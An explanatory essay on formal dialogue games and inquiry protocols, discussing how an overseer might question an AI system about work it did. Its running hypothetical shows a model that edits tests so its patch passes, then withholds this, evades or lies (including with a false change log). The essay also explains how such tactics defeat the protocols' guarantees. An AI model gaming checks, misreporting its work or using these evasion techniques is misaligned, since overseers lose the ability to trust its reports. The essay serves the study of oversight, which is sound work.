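# Formal inquiry dialogues for questioning AI systems

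## What is a formal dialogue game, and why question an AI system with one?

A formal dialogue game is a conversation with explicit rules. The rules determine what each party may say at each point, how each utterance changes a public record, when the conversation ends and what its result is. Philosophers built the first modern games of this kind to study fallacies, and computer scientists later adopted them as protocols for programs that need to exchange reasons. Dialogue games are part of argumentation theory, the study of how people, and now machines, support and attack claims.

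The games are relevant to AI because people now have to decide whether to accept what an AI system tells them about work they did not do and cannot fully check. Asking the system questions is an obvious thing to try, but it is less clear whether rules improve the questioning, since most of the games assume parties who cooperate or are at least equally matched.

Suppose a software team asks an AI model to repair a fault in a program. The model submits a patch and states that it is correct and that all the tests pass. The tests do pass, but only because the model edited some of them, which it does not mention. The team member who must accept or reject the patch is the overseer, and the model is the respondent. The overseer wants the model's grounds for its claim and any information it has that would weaken those grounds, all stated in a form she can hold it to later. But she has no particular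 reason to ask about the tests.

The respondent can fail the overseer in several ways. Evasion is a reply that does not answer the question, as when she asks whether these are the project's original tests and the model remarks that test suites change all the time. Withholding is leaving out relevant information while saying nothing false, as the model did in its first report. If the model answers that it never touched the tests, it lies. Anyone who reads the transcript closely can spot evasion, but the overseer will notice withholding only if she already suspects what is missing. To catch a lie, she needs either a contradiction or evidence from outside the conversation.

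Wen and Zhai (2024), in *Classification of Information-Seeking Dialogue*, give an everyday example of the first two. A buyer haggling over a price of $50 asks what the product sells for elsewhere, and the seller replies that it is a handicraft and the market price does not measure its value. They argue that a seller who knows the market price and finds it unfavourable will either withhold it or give an evasive partial answer. They leave adversarial direct answers out of their classification because they think an adversary would be too cautious to give one. That seems wrong for the patch, because a model that wants the overseer to accept its work has a good reason to answer directly and falsely.

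### The parts of a game

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) gives a specification that covers most of the systems in the literature. A game has a topic language, in which the parties state propositions, and a communication language, which lets them act on a proposition: claim it, challenge it, concede it, retract it, argue for it, or ask the other party's opinion of it. The protocol determines the legal moves at each stage. Effect rules determine what each move does to the parties' commitments, and outcome rules determine the result. Some games also have a context, a body of knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant statutes in a lawsuit. *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* (McBurney and Parsons, 2009) divides the rules a little more finely, with separate rules for how a dialogue starts, who speaks when, and how it ends.

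Each party has a commitment store, the public record of what it has asserted or conceded. The idea comes from Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970), which describes the store as "a kind of persona of beliefs" (quoted in McBurney and Parsons) that need not match the speaker's real beliefs. Prakken gives the example of an accused person who defends his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty.

A dialogue about the patch makes a short example. In it, *correct* stands for "the patch is correct", *pass* for "all the tests pass" and *original* for "the tests are the ones the project had before". Under the usual effect rules, claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the speaker's commitment store, giving an argument adds at least its premises, and challenges and questions add nothing.

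| Move | Respondent's store afterwards | Overseer's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The respondent claims *correct* | *correct* | empty |
| 2. The overseer challenges *correct* | *correct* | empty |
| 3. The respondent argues: *correct*, since *pass* | *correct*, *pass* | empty |
| 4. The overseer concedes *pass* | *correct*, *pass* | *pass* |
| 5. The overseer asks whether *original* holds | *correct*, *pass* | *pass* |
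| 6. The respondent declares no commitment to *original* | *correct*, *pass* | *pass* |

The overseer makes two moves in a row, 4 and 5, which some protocols allow and others forbid. Move 6 retracts something that was never asserted, which is legal in many systems. Prakken lists the typical replies to a question as a claim, a claim of the opposite, and a retraction. A party that retracts something it never asserted is declaring that it takes no position. The stores are the same after move 6 as after move 4, so someone who read only the stores would not learn that the overseer had asked about the tests. A reader therefore also needs the full history of moves.

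Formally, a dialogue terminates when the protocol permits no further move. The outcome depends on the kind of game. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, with two parties, the proponent wins as soon as the opponent concedes the main claim, and the opponent wins as soon as the proponent retracts it. Neither has happened in the patch game, and a stubborn respondent can refuse ever to retract. In conflict resolution, the result does not depend only on the parties' commitments. A court, for example, can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence throughout. An overseer needs a game of this second kind, so that she can reject the patch even if the respondent never retracts its claim. She also needs a limit on length, because parties who may introduce any premises they like can keep answering challenges with new claims, and new claims with new challenges, without end.

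### Protocol and strategy

A protocol determines which moves are legal, and a party's strategy determines which of them it makes. In Prakken's notation, *D* is the set of legal finite dialogues and *P(d)* is the set of moves that the protocol allows after dialogue *d*. A move *m* is in *P(d)* exactly when *d* followed by *m* is in *D*. A strategy for a party is a function that assigns one move to every legal dialogue in which it is that party's turn. The strategy is winning if following it achieves the party's goal whatever the other side does.

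After move 5 of the patch game, *P(d)* contains three replies to the overseer's question. A candid respondent claims that *original* is false, which puts an admission in its store that the overseer can use. A lying respondent claims *original*. An evasive respondent makes the move in the table. All three replies are legal, so a theorem about the protocol alone covers all three respondents. A theorem that also assumes a particular strategy covers only respondents that follow that strategy. Many of the field's attractive results assume one. For example, Black and Hunter's *An Inquiry Dialogue System* supplies a strategy that selects exactly one legal move at each point, and its guarantees hold for the dialogues that this strategy generates.

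Some designers have tried to write honesty into the protocol. In one family of systems, a "confident" party may assert only propositions for which it can construct an argument. A "careful" party must also have no stronger counterargument, and a "thoughtful" party needs an argument that survives when all the arguments and counterarguments are considered together. In *Applications of Argumentation-based dialogues*, Xydis, Castagna and colleagues describe a system that refers to the players' private knowledge bases in this way to secure their rationality and honesty.

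When a rule makes the legality of a move depend on the speaker's beliefs, the protocol loses what Prakken calls a public semantics, because the other party may be unable to see those beliefs. This may do no harm among programs whose designers can inspect them. But an overseer who cannot inspect them cannot tell whether the respondent broke the rule, so the rule is better treated as an assumption about the respondent's strategy.

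The rules of a dialogue game do not themselves give a party any reason to prefer one legal move to another. McBurney and Parsons point out that dialogue games, unlike the games of economic theory, do not include payoffs for winning or losing.

### Six types of dialogue

The moves that make sense in a dialogue depend on what the parties are trying to do. The standard classification of dialogues comes from the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). The table follows Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney's summary of this classification in *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*.

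| Type | Starting situation | Shared goal | Each party's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The parties hold conflicting views | Resolve the conflict by verbal means | Persuade the other |
| Negotiation | Interests conflict, but the parties need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the best of it for oneself |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | More knowledge, and agreement about it | Find a proof or destroy one |
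| Information-seeking | One party lacks knowledge | Spread knowledge and reveal positions | Gain, pass on, show or hide personal knowledge |
| Deliberation | Someone has to act | Reach a decision | Influence the outcome |
| Eristic (a quarrel) | Conflict and antagonism | Some accommodation in the relationship | Hit the other party and win over the onlookers |

Walton and Krabbe did not present the list as complete. It has no separate row for examination dialogue, in which a questioner draws out a position to test it.

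The word "hide" in the fourth row matters because it allows for a respondent that does not want to disclose information. Later versions of the table omit it, and the one in Macagno (2008), *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory*, has only "acquire or give information". Wen and Zhai object to the cooperative reading that goes with this wording. They argue that a respondent inherits its attitude from the wider exchange, so someone questioned during a negotiation responds as a negotiator. McBurney and Parsons object more fundamentally to the third column. They argue that only participants have goals, and that a participant may enter a negotiation to delay a deal or gather information, and may conceal that it is doing so. If they are right, the "shared goal" of a dialogue is at most an ostensible purpose, and an overseer should not infer from the type of conversation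 that the respondent is pursuing it.

The patch case partly fits three rows. The overseer doesn't know whether the model edited the tests, but the model does, so her question is information-seeking. Neither of them may know whether the patch is correct, which is the starting point of an inquiry. The model has also made a claim that the overseer doubts, and for Prakken doubt is enough to make her an opponent in a persuasion dialogue. Most real conversations mix the types or shift between them, and a few minutes of questioning about one patch could easily include all three.

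### Arguments, attack and defeat

Many of the later systems track arguments as well as single propositions. An argument consists of a claim and the support from which the claim follows, usually by rules that allow exceptions. In Black and Hunter's version, every belief has a preference level, with 1 the most preferred, and an argument takes the level of its least preferred belief. One argument attacks another if its claim contradicts the other's claim or an intermediate conclusion the other relies on. The attack counts as a defeat only if the attacker's level is at least as preferred as that of the part of the other argument it attacks.

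Here are three arguments about the patch, with levels chosen for illustration.

- *A*: the tests pass (level 1), and a patch that passes its tests is normally correct (level 3). So the patch is correct.
- *B*: the model edited the tests (level 2), and a patch whose author edited its tests is normally faulty (level 2). So the patch is not correct.
- *C*: the change log lists no test files (level 1), and files missing from the log are normally untouched (level 1). So the model did not edit the tests.

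*A* and *B* attack each other, but only *B* defeats its target, because *B* is at level 2, *A* is at level 3, and the lower level takes priority. *C*, at level 1, attacks *B*'s premise about editing and defeats *B*. Black and Hunter arrange the arguments as a tree, with *A* at the root and each defeater below the argument it defeats, and mark the tree from the bottom up. An argument is marked undefeated if it has no defeaters or if all its defeaters are marked defeated, and defeated otherwise. *C* is therefore undefeated, so *B* is defeated and *A* is undefeated.

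Phan Minh Dung's abstract theory, published in 1995, represents the same situation as a graph, with arguments as points and successful attacks as arrows. Xydis and colleagues give its first condition: a set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends its members, meaning that whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument. If *C* attacks *B* and *B* attacks *A*, then {*A*, *C*}, {*C*} and the empty set are admissible, but {*A*} is not, because nothing in it attacks *B*. In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, Fan and Toni prove a formal connection between dialogues and graphs of this kind for three well-known standards of acceptability.

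In the story, though, the model did edit the tests. If it withholds that fact, nobody puts *B* forward and *A* stands unopposed. If *B* comes up anyway and the model has written a false change log, *C* defeats *B* and *A* stands again. The calculation is correct both times, given the arguments put forward. But the overseer controls the ranking. Black and Hunter expect preference levels to reflect the source of a belief, so that a clinical guideline outranks a small trial. If the overseer puts the respondent's own logs at level 4, *C* still attacks *B* but no longer defeats it, and *A* falls. This helps against the lie but not against the withholding.

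*B* is also a stronger objection than she needs. Her natural complaint is that passing edited tests shows nothing either way. This is an undercut, an attack on the step from premises to conclusion, whereas a rebuttal attacks the conclusion. The definition of attack in Black and Hunter's system covers only contradictory claims, so in *B* she has to assert that the patch is faulty.

### From fallacies to software agents

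Hamblin wanted to explain what goes wrong in a fallacy, and he thought the answer lay partly in how the discussion was conducted. He proposed to study what he called dialectical systems, each "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues" (quoted in *Wittgenstein’s Influence On Hamblin’s Concept Of ‘Dialectical’*, 2010). His games had two players, each with a commitment store, and five kinds of utterance: a statement, a declaration of no commitment, a "why", a question, and a demand that the other player resolve an inconsistency.

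He cited medieval models, the *obligationes*, as Uckelman notes in *Obligationes as Formal Dialogue Systems*. In these disputations, a respondent accepted a proposition, typically a false one, and then had to answer an opponent without contradicting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* gives an example under the rules that Walter Burley wrote down around 1302. The respondent, who is not in Rome, accepts "You are in Rome". The opponent proposes "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", which the respondent must grant because it is true and does not conflict with what he accepted. He must then grant that he is a bishop, because this follows from the two earlier statements. His answers are consistent even though he is not in Rome, so an overseer who relies on contradictions to expose a false story could miss one like this.

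Philosophers and logicians developed Hamblin's games through the 1970s and 1980s, and Walton and Krabbe's 1995 book connected the formal rules to the purposes people have in talking. By then researchers in AI and law had taken an interest, because legal reasoning depends on fair procedure as well as logic. Designers of software agents, programs that act on their own and deal with one another, gave their agents general-purpose languages. These left an agent with too many possible utterances at every turn, as McBurney and Parsons explain, and the rules of a dialogue game reduced the number of options.

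Some of these designers wanted the participants to cooperate. Black and Hunter drew on medicine, where people with different knowledge pool it and accept the defeat of their own arguments if the joint result is better. They contrast this with law, where each side defends its own arguments and tries to defeat the other's. The example of the overseer and her patch seems closer to law.

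## What does an inquiry dialogue guarantee, and what does it assume?

Black and Hunter assumed cooperative parties because they wanted a guarantee about the result. They argue that in a safety-critical field such as medicine, the outcome of a dialogue should depend on the parties' beliefs and not on their strategy. Their benchmark is the conclusion a single reasoner would reach with all the beliefs of both parties.

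Earlier inquiry protocols could miss that conclusion. The protocol by Amgoud, Maudet, Parsons and Wooldridge could end without an argument for the topic even when the parties' combined beliefs contained one. The protocol by McBurney and Parsons let the parties exchange arguments but not build one together, and neither protocol included a strategy.

### Beliefs, moves and the query store

A belief in Black and Hunter's system is a pair (*φ*, *L*), where *φ* is either a fact or a rule of the form "if *a* and *b*, then *c*", and *L* is its preference level. All beliefs are defeasible, meaning that other information can overturn them. Each party has a finite set of beliefs, which may contradict one another. The beliefs that support an argument must be consistent with one another, and the argument must need all of them.

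A party can make only three moves: open, assert and close. It cannot challenge or concede, and it cannot retract, so the commitment stores only grow. Each party may use the beliefs in the other's store in its own arguments. A dialogue ends when the two parties close it in consecutive moves.

The moves serve two kinds of dialogue. In an argument inquiry, the topic is a rule and the parties try to construct an argument for its conclusion. Opening one creates a query store, which contains the rule's conditions and its conclusion. While that inquiry is open, a party may assert only arguments whose claim is in the query store, but it may also open a further inquiry into any rule whose conclusion is in the store. In a warrant inquiry, the topic is a fact and the parties try to find out whether an argument for it survives all the counterarguments. The parties can open argument inquiries within a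 warrant inquiry, because some relevant arguments require beliefs from both parties.

In Black and Hunter's medical example, which they warn is not reliable medicine, a surgeon's software agent must decide whether a patient should have a mammogram. Under its two rules, non-cyclical breast pain calls for a mammogram (level 3) and pregnancy rules one out (level 1). The patient's agent holds the facts that she has breast pain (level 1), that the pain is non-cyclical (level 1) and that she is pregnant (level 2). Neither agent alone can construct an argument for or against the mammogram. The surgeon's agent opens a warrant inquiry, and inside it an argument inquiry into the rule about pain. This places both conditions of the rule in the query store, so the patient's agent asserts the two matching facts, and the surgeon's agent assembles the argument for a mammogram. In a second nested inquiry,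 into the rule about pregnancy, the patient's agent asserts that she is pregnant. The argument against the mammogram is at level 2 and the argument for it is at level 3. The lower level takes precedence, so the mammogram is not warranted. The dialogue takes 17 moves.

In a warrant inquiry, the first argument anyone asserts for the topic becomes the root of the tree, and the marking rule from the previous section determines whether it stands. Black and Hunter take the tree from García and Simari's Defeasible Logic Programming, a formalism for a single agent that reasons with inconsistent information, and keep its conditions on each branch. All the arguments on one side of a branch must be consistent with each other. Nobody may reuse an argument, or part of one, from higher up the branch, which rules out circular disputes and keeps the branches finite. If an argument defeats its target only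 because the two are equally preferred, any reply must be strictly preferred to that argument. A party may assert an argument only if it is the first for the topic or would change the tree, which keeps the parties on the subject.

### The strategy and the theorems

Black and Hunter call their strategy exhaustive. On its turn, a party lists the legal assertions it can construct from its own beliefs and the other party's commitment store. If there are any, it chooses one by an arbitrary numbering and asserts it. If there are none, it lists the legal inquiries it could open into rules it believes, and opens one. It moves to close the dialogue only when both lists are empty.

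The definitions below use *Σ₁* and *Σ₂* for the two sets of beliefs, and *Σ₁* ∪ *Σ₂* for the pool that contains both.

- An argument inquiry is sound if the pool is enough to construct every argument in its outcome. It is complete if its outcome includes every argument that the pool supports for a claim in the query store.
- A warrant inquiry is sound if, whenever it accepts its root argument, that argument is also undefeated in the tree built from the pool. It is complete if it accepts its root argument whenever the argument is undefeated in that tree.

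Black and Hunter prove all these properties for dialogues in which both parties follow the exhaustive strategy, no matter how the beliefs are divided between them. They also prove that such dialogues end, because the parties have finitely many beliefs and are not allowed to repeat themselves.

The proof for warrant inquiry compares the tree the dialogue produces with the tree the parties' pooled beliefs would produce. Under the strategy, the parties assert only beliefs that one of them holds, so every branch of the dialogue's tree also exists in the pooled tree. If a branch of the pooled tree were missing from the dialogue's tree, at least one party would still have had an assertion to make or an inquiry to open, and the strategy would not have let that party close the dialogue. So the trees are identical and their roots get the same mark.

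One could get the same answer by pooling the beliefs and reasoning from them directly. Black and Hunter reply that privacy may forbid this, or the belief bases may be too large to transmit. Their dialogue shares only what could be relevant to the topic. They also admit that the pooled answer is an ideal benchmark only if the parties are equally expert. A consultant discussing a diagnosis with a medical student might do better to ignore the student's beliefs. The benchmark also does not test truth, so if both parties wrongly believe that a patch is correct, a sound and complete dialogue will confirm their mistake. Pooled-belief soundness therefore differs from a false-acceptance bound, which limits the chance of accepting a false claim whatever the respondent says.

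### The patch case

Suppose the overseer and the model use this system to discuss the patch. She believes *pass* ("the tests pass") and the rule *pass → correct*, both at level 2. The model believes *edited* ("the tests were edited") and the rule *edited → not correct*, both at level 1, which is preferred to level 2.

| Turn | The model follows the strategy | The model withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overseer | Opens a warrant inquiry into *correct* | The same |
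| 2. Model | Closes, having no argument for *correct* | The same |
| 3. Overseer | Asserts *correct*, on the basis of *pass* and *pass → correct* | The same |
| 4. Model | Asserts *not correct*, on the basis of *edited* and *edited → not correct* | Closes |
| 5. Overseer | Opens a nested inquiry into her own rule | Closes, which ends the dialogue |
| Later turns | The nested inquiries add no new beliefs, and both parties close | None |
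| Result | The claim is defeated | The claim stands |

The withholding model broke no rule of the protocol, since closing is legal at every turn. At turn 5, the overseer can keep the dialogue open only if she has another argument to assert or another rule to inquire into.

By Black and Hunter's definitions, soundness failed here, because the dialogue accepted an argument that the pooled beliefs defeat. Completeness would have failed if a party had withheld an argument that defends the root. A respondent can make a dialogue unsound by staying silent, because a defeasible argument stands until someone produces a defeater. This could not happen in ordinary deductive logic, where a valid proof stays valid no matter what other information is added.

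Suppose that the overseer suspects the tests and holds the rule *edited → not correct* herself. Following the strategy, she then opens a nested inquiry into that rule at turn 5, which puts *edited* in the query store, much as the surgeon's rule brought up the pregnancy. This is the closest she can come to asking a question in this system. The model can close this inquiry too, but so would an honest model that had left the tests alone. The protocol does not allow a denial in the nested inquiry, because the query store contains *edited* but not its negation, or in the outer dialogue, because a denial would not change the tree there. The two models would produce the same transcript, so the overseer could not tell from it whether the tests had been edited.

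A model willing to invent beliefs has more options. The strategy, not the protocol, requires parties to assert only what follows from their own beliefs and the other party's store. If the overseer found signs of the editing and asserted them, the model could reply with something like the false change log of the previous section and, unless somebody else assigns the levels, give it level 1. The proof that dialogues end does not apply if the model invents beliefs, because it assumes that the parties draw on a finite set of beliefs.

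The theorems still hold in part if the model withholds beliefs but never invents them. Every argument in the outcome of an argument inquiry still follows from beliefs that the parties hold. In a warrant inquiry, the overseer can rely on a rejection, though not on an acceptance, under three conditions. She must follow the strategy, the model must assert everything that helps its claim and withhold only arguments that hurt it, and no withheld argument may be one that would have hurt the claim in one branch and helped it in another. The tree then lacks only attacks on the claim's side, and their absence cannot harm the root. If the root is defeated anyway, the pooled beliefs would defeat it too. This is of limited use to someone who mainly fears accepting a faulty patch.

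### Where the guarantee comes from

Soundness and completeness came from the exhaustive strategy, which depends on the model's private beliefs, so the overseer cannot check whether the model follows it. A rule against closing the dialogue while one still has something relevant to assert would fail in the same way as the honesty rules in the previous section. The overseer would need either access to the model's beliefs or a way to motivate it to disclose them. Fan and Toni have a theorem about incentives for disclosure, but it requires payoffs that Black and Hunter's game does not include.

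Black and Hunter compare their inquiry system with one of Prakken's systems for persuasion. They find that the two produce very similar dialogues, and conclude that the difference lies in how parties choose strategically among the legal moves. For example, they mention that a party may hold back knowledge in order to convince the other side. On that account, the overseer at turn 4 believes she is taking part in an inquiry while the model is conducting a persuasion dialogue, and she could not tell the difference from any move in the transcript.

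Inquiry systems built on a different logic can depend on disclosure too. *Tractable Inquiry in Information-Rich Environments* (Dunin-Keplicz and Strachocka, 2015) describes a system for any number of agents, in which a statement can be true, false, unknown or inconsistent. It uses the same benchmark of pooled beliefs and assumes that agents do not withhold information. The soundness proof relies on that assumption. If the dialogue and the pool disagreed, some relevant rule or fact would be missing from the record, which would mean that it "was not uttered by the agent, which contradicts our assumptions". In the patch case, the agent did leave a relevant rule or fact unsaid.

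They also show that full cooperation isn't enough if the questioning stops too early. Under their "narrow-minded" strategy, a question leaves the query store as soon as any evidence settles it. In their counterexample, three agents must decide whether to enter a building where a suspect may be holding a hostage. The question of where the suspect is closes early, so one agent never uses its rule about an armed suspect and the sound of shots. The dialogue ends with "unknown", although the agents' pooled beliefs give "true". The "open-minded" strategy, which never drops a question, is sound and complete. An overseer who moves on after the first satisfactory answer follows something like the narrow-minded strategy, and would lose the guarantee even with an honest respondent.

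### A roadmap for inquiry with language models

*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) proposes inquiry dialogues as a way for people and language models to make ethically significant decisions together. The model would learn a person's values during the conversation. In one example, an assistant offers a user a holiday in Dubai or Miami. She prefers Miami, the assistant asks why, and she cites Amnesty International on labour practices in Dubai. The assistant plans the trip to Miami and can use what it learned in later decisions.

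Much of the proposal relies on argument schemes, which are templates for common patterns of reasoning. Argument from expert opinion is one. Each scheme comes with critical questions that test an argument of that kind. The roadmap lists these requirements for a working system:

- a strategy for choosing which scheme or critical question to use at each point;
- a way of completing arguments that a speaker has only partly stated;
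- schemes and critical questions made for ethical reasoning;
- further schemes for arguing about why one value or argument should take priority over another;
- proofs of soundness and completeness for dialogues that include such arguments about priority;
- moves other than attack and support, such as showing a speaker that she has contradicted herself, with an account of how beliefs change in response.

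Most research on argumentation dialogues has dealt with persuasion. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want to replace that focus, arguing that persuasion dialogues are zero-sum and so do not suit joint reasoning. Under the rules of persuasion, they say, each party constructs its own arguments and cannot attack them. In inquiry, several parties can contribute to a single argument, and a party should be able to attack its own, since the aim is to get at the truth. An overseer would welcome a respondent that attacked its own claims, but a rule permitting this has no effect on one that prefers not to.

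The roadmap's hoped-for theorems would require parties who are "honest and are exhaustive in submitting locutions licensed by the protocol". The roadmap calls this a reasonable assumption given the collaborative aims. That seems fair in the holiday case, where the user knows her own values, wants the assistant to know them too, and gains nothing by withholding them. In the patch case, however, the model has the decisive information, and the overseer's collaborative aims are not evidence that the model shares those aims.

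The roadmap also allows for a weaker benchmark, in which a dialogue can establish what follows from the beliefs the parties have publicly asserted, rather than from everything they believe. This guarantee holds even if a party withholds beliefs, because it requires only correct calculation from the record. In the patch case, *correct* does follow from what the two parties asserted. The overseer would be wrong only if she took that result to reflect all the information the model had.

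### The case for inquiry in cooperative work

Much work with AI systems is cooperative, with a person and a model each holding part of the answer and neither having a reason to hide its part. Nobody designed inquiry dialogues for suspect witnesses, so it is unfair to judge them by the patch in these cooperative cases. But the overseer still has to find out whether hers is such a case, and she can't do that from inside the dialogue.

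Even willing people leave things out, however. Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, designed a game for medical experts after reviewing fourteen articles on communication between them. They report that hierarchy and excessive workload are among the causes of failure, and neither requires dishonesty. In their game, any participant can refuse to end the dialogue and point to a statement of their own that still awaits a response. In their example, one doctor recommends an extra thyroid test, the others ignore it and move to close the dialogue, and he blocks the closing until they respond. An overseer whose question went unanswered could use such a move, but Black and Hunter's protocol does not include one.

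The same game would also hurt the overseer by treating her silence as agreement. Shaheen and colleagues assume that participants are assertive as well as cooperative, so they treat anything that nobody has challenged by the end as agreed. If the overseer does not think to challenge "all the tests pass", the final record will show that she accepted it.

In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) suggest that a language model should generate the arguments and a separate formal solver should calculate which of them stand. Each argument would point to the passages of source text behind it. If a physician adds that the patient has a condition that makes a drug unsafe, the solver recalculates, and the recommendation may change. The pointers should make invented evidence easier to catch, but they don't help with an argument that the model never generated.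 In this example, the physician knows about the condition and brings it up. Vasileiou and colleagues also say that such systems still need clear roles and dialogue protocols, including rules for who starts, how to resolve disagreements and when to stop.

Researchers have done more work on the abilities that the roadmap asked for. In preliminary tests in 2024, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues found that language models could classify arguments by scheme and explain their choices, but confused similar schemes. They then published a systematic evaluation, *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (2025). In 2026, Vasileiou and colleagues reported that larger models classify complex schemes well from a few examples, but that smaller ones remain inadequate. Skill at classifying schemes makes a model better at finding every argument that bears on a claim, as the exhaustive strategy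 requires. It presumably also makes the model better at recognising which of those arguments would defeat its own claim.

*GroundWork* (2026) describes a working system in which people and a language model build and revise a shared graph of arguments about a collection of documents. Its study with experts found that similar argument structures can come from very different reasoning processes and different divisions of labour between person and machine. So a reader who sees only the finished graph cannot tell from its shape who looked for objections or how hard they looked.

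## Which type of dialogue copes best with a respondent that hides things?

In an inquiry, the model could close the dialogue at every turn without penalty. Other types of dialogue assume less goodwill, and some penalize silence. Of the five types in the table, examination dialogue copes best, because a respondent that declines to answer loses whenever the questioner can work out the answer anyway. But examination does not catch a respondent whose lies are consistent with each other.

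| Type | Assumption about the respondent's aims | Is "no comment" legal? | What "no comment" costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | It wants to settle the question jointly | Yes | Nothing |
| Information-seeking | None in the formal protocol | Yes | Nothing, and the dialogue ends |
| Persuasion | It may not want to settle the dispute, but it will not derail the dialogue | No | A party that does not support its claim fails to persuade |
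| Interrogation | It may be unwilling to answer | Depends on the institution | Depends on the institution |
| Examination | It may want to hide its position | Yes | The game, if the questioner can deduce the answer |

The rows for inquiry, information-seeking and persuasion follow three short protocols compared in *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?* (Cogan, Parsons and McBurney, 2005).

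### Declining to answer

The information-seeking protocol first appeared in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2002). The questioner asks whether *p* is true, and the respondent asserts *p*, its negation, or *U*, a symbol meaning that it cannot give an answer, for whatever reason. The questioner may challenge *p* or its negation, and the respondent must then supply the support for it. She may not challenge *U*, which ends the dialogue immediately. If the overseer asks whether the tests are the original ones and the model replies *U*, she cannot tell from the reply whether the model doesn't know or is withholding the answer.

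In the version by Cogan and colleagues, a questioner can start an information-seeking dialogue only if it lacks the answer, wants it, and does not believe that the respondent lacks it too. The rules set no condition on what the respondent wants, which fits Walton and Krabbe's table, where hiding knowledge is a possible aim in information-seeking. Inquiry is stricter, since the party that starts one must believe that the other also intends to reach agreement. *U* is legal in inquiry as well, and the dialogue moves on after it.

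A direct answer does not help much if the respondent is lying. When the overseer challenges "the tests are original", the model can offer the same sentence as support, because in this logic a proposition counts as an argument for itself. The protocol forbids her to repeat a challenge, so she can get no further. Parsons and colleagues distinguish three attitudes. A credulous questioner accepts a proposition if any argument backs it, a cautious one accepts it unless she has a stronger argument against it, and a skeptical one accepts it only if its argument survives every counterargument she knows. The overseer knows nothing against the model's answer, so she accepts it under all three. Their theorems assume a respondent that asserts only what its own beliefs support.

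Persuasion has no *U*. When one party claims *p*, the other must accept it, assert its negation or challenge it. After a challenge, the claimant must give support or the dialogue ends in failure. In the patch example, this makes the model defend its own claim, as it should, but the protocol doesn't let the overseer ask questions. She can challenge *correct* and, if the model cites *pass* in support, challenge that too. She can't ask about *original*, because the model never asserted it.

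Cogan and colleagues argue that a persuasion dialogue can take place even if the other party doesn't want the dispute settled, as long as they don't try to derail or prolong the conversation. One example is people who are polite to evangelists on the doorstep. In a footnote, Cogan and colleagues allow that someone might have reason not to cooperate even that much, for example with police officers who want a confession.

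*Information-seeking agent dialogs with permissions and arguments*, by Doutre, McBurney and colleagues, describes a protocol that lets the questioner argue against a respondent's refusal to answer. In its example, a British man called Robert is unconscious in a Brussels hospital with a suspected heart attack. The hospital's software agent asks his London doctor's agent for his health record. The London agent sends his history of diabetes but refuses to send his psychiatric history, because Robert gave only limited consent. It gives way after the Brussels agent argues that his life may be at stake, that European law takes precedence over British law in this case, and that the family might sue the doctor if Robert died.

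An overseer could usefully borrow this rule, because a model that had to defend its refusals could not avoid a question by answering *U*. But the argument was possible only because the London agent said it was withholding something and gave its reason. If it had sent the diabetes record and called it complete, the Brussels agent would have had nothing to contest.

### Interrogation

Walton (2003), in *The interrogation as a type of dialogue*, classifies interrogation as a subtype of information-seeking dialogue and describes its goals, rules, participants and techniques. He mainly asks whether an argument made during an interrogation can be correct by the standards of that type of dialogue, or whether interrogation is merely a degenerate form of rational discussion. He also analyses negotiation tactics and some deceptive tactics connected with the traditional fallacies. These tactics would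 be of little use if the respondent volunteered everything.

The institution that conducts an interrogation determines whether the respondent may stay silent. Police in England and Wales tell suspects that they may stay silent but that their silence could count against them. This warning concerns the burden of proof.

Wen and Zhai sort replies into non-answers, partial answers and direct answers. They count any reply that does not help to solve the question as a non-answer, even if it is relevant or asks for clarification. Their haggling seller may give a non-answer because the market price is unfavourable to him, because it makes little difference to him and he is being cautious, or because he does not know it. If the price helps him, he states it directly. Wen and Zhai note that cooperative respondents also give non-answers when they do not know the answer or have misunderstood an ambiguous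 question. An overseer should probably expect a model with something to hide to behave much like the seller, answering most questions directly and truthfully but a few vaguely.

Ambiguous questions also give the respondent room to hide things. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) gives the example "Are these clothes dirty?", where the truthful answer may depend on whether the clothes are for lounging at home or for a party. Similarly, a model could truthfully answer yes to "Are the tests in order?" if it took the question to mean that the tests run. In *Why there are no guarantees for interrogators*, McHoul (1987) looked at questions that could be requests for information or something else, such as complaints, warnings or threats. He found that the person under interrogation has much more say than the interrogator in which of these a question turns out to be. If the overseer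 asks "Did you really need to change so many files?", the model may treat it as a complaint and apologise without listing the files.

### An investigator and a suspect

*Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) presents a dialogue of this kind designed to find out whether an opaque machine learning system complies with a policy. An investigator agent turns the policy into topics to ask about. A suspect agent, which contains the learning system, reports in the policy's terms what the system does with inputs that fit the topic. An acceptance protocol then determines whether the reported behaviour complies.

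The example is a film recommender trained on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. It takes a user and a film and returns a list of ten films. The policy's one rule is that if the film is an independently produced action film with a female director, the recommendations must cover at least ten genres. The data contains few such films. The investigator generates seven topics from this rule: each of the three features alone, each pair, and all three together.

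The suspect answers with arguments, each pairing an input with a label for the output. The label is "high variety" for more than ten genres, "medium" for six to ten and "low" for five or fewer. A list with exactly ten genres satisfies the rule but gets the label "medium", so the choice of labels can affect the verdict. Two arguments attack each other if the user is the same and the films are similar but the labels differ. An attack is a sign that the recommender behaves inconsistently, and no party has to raise it.

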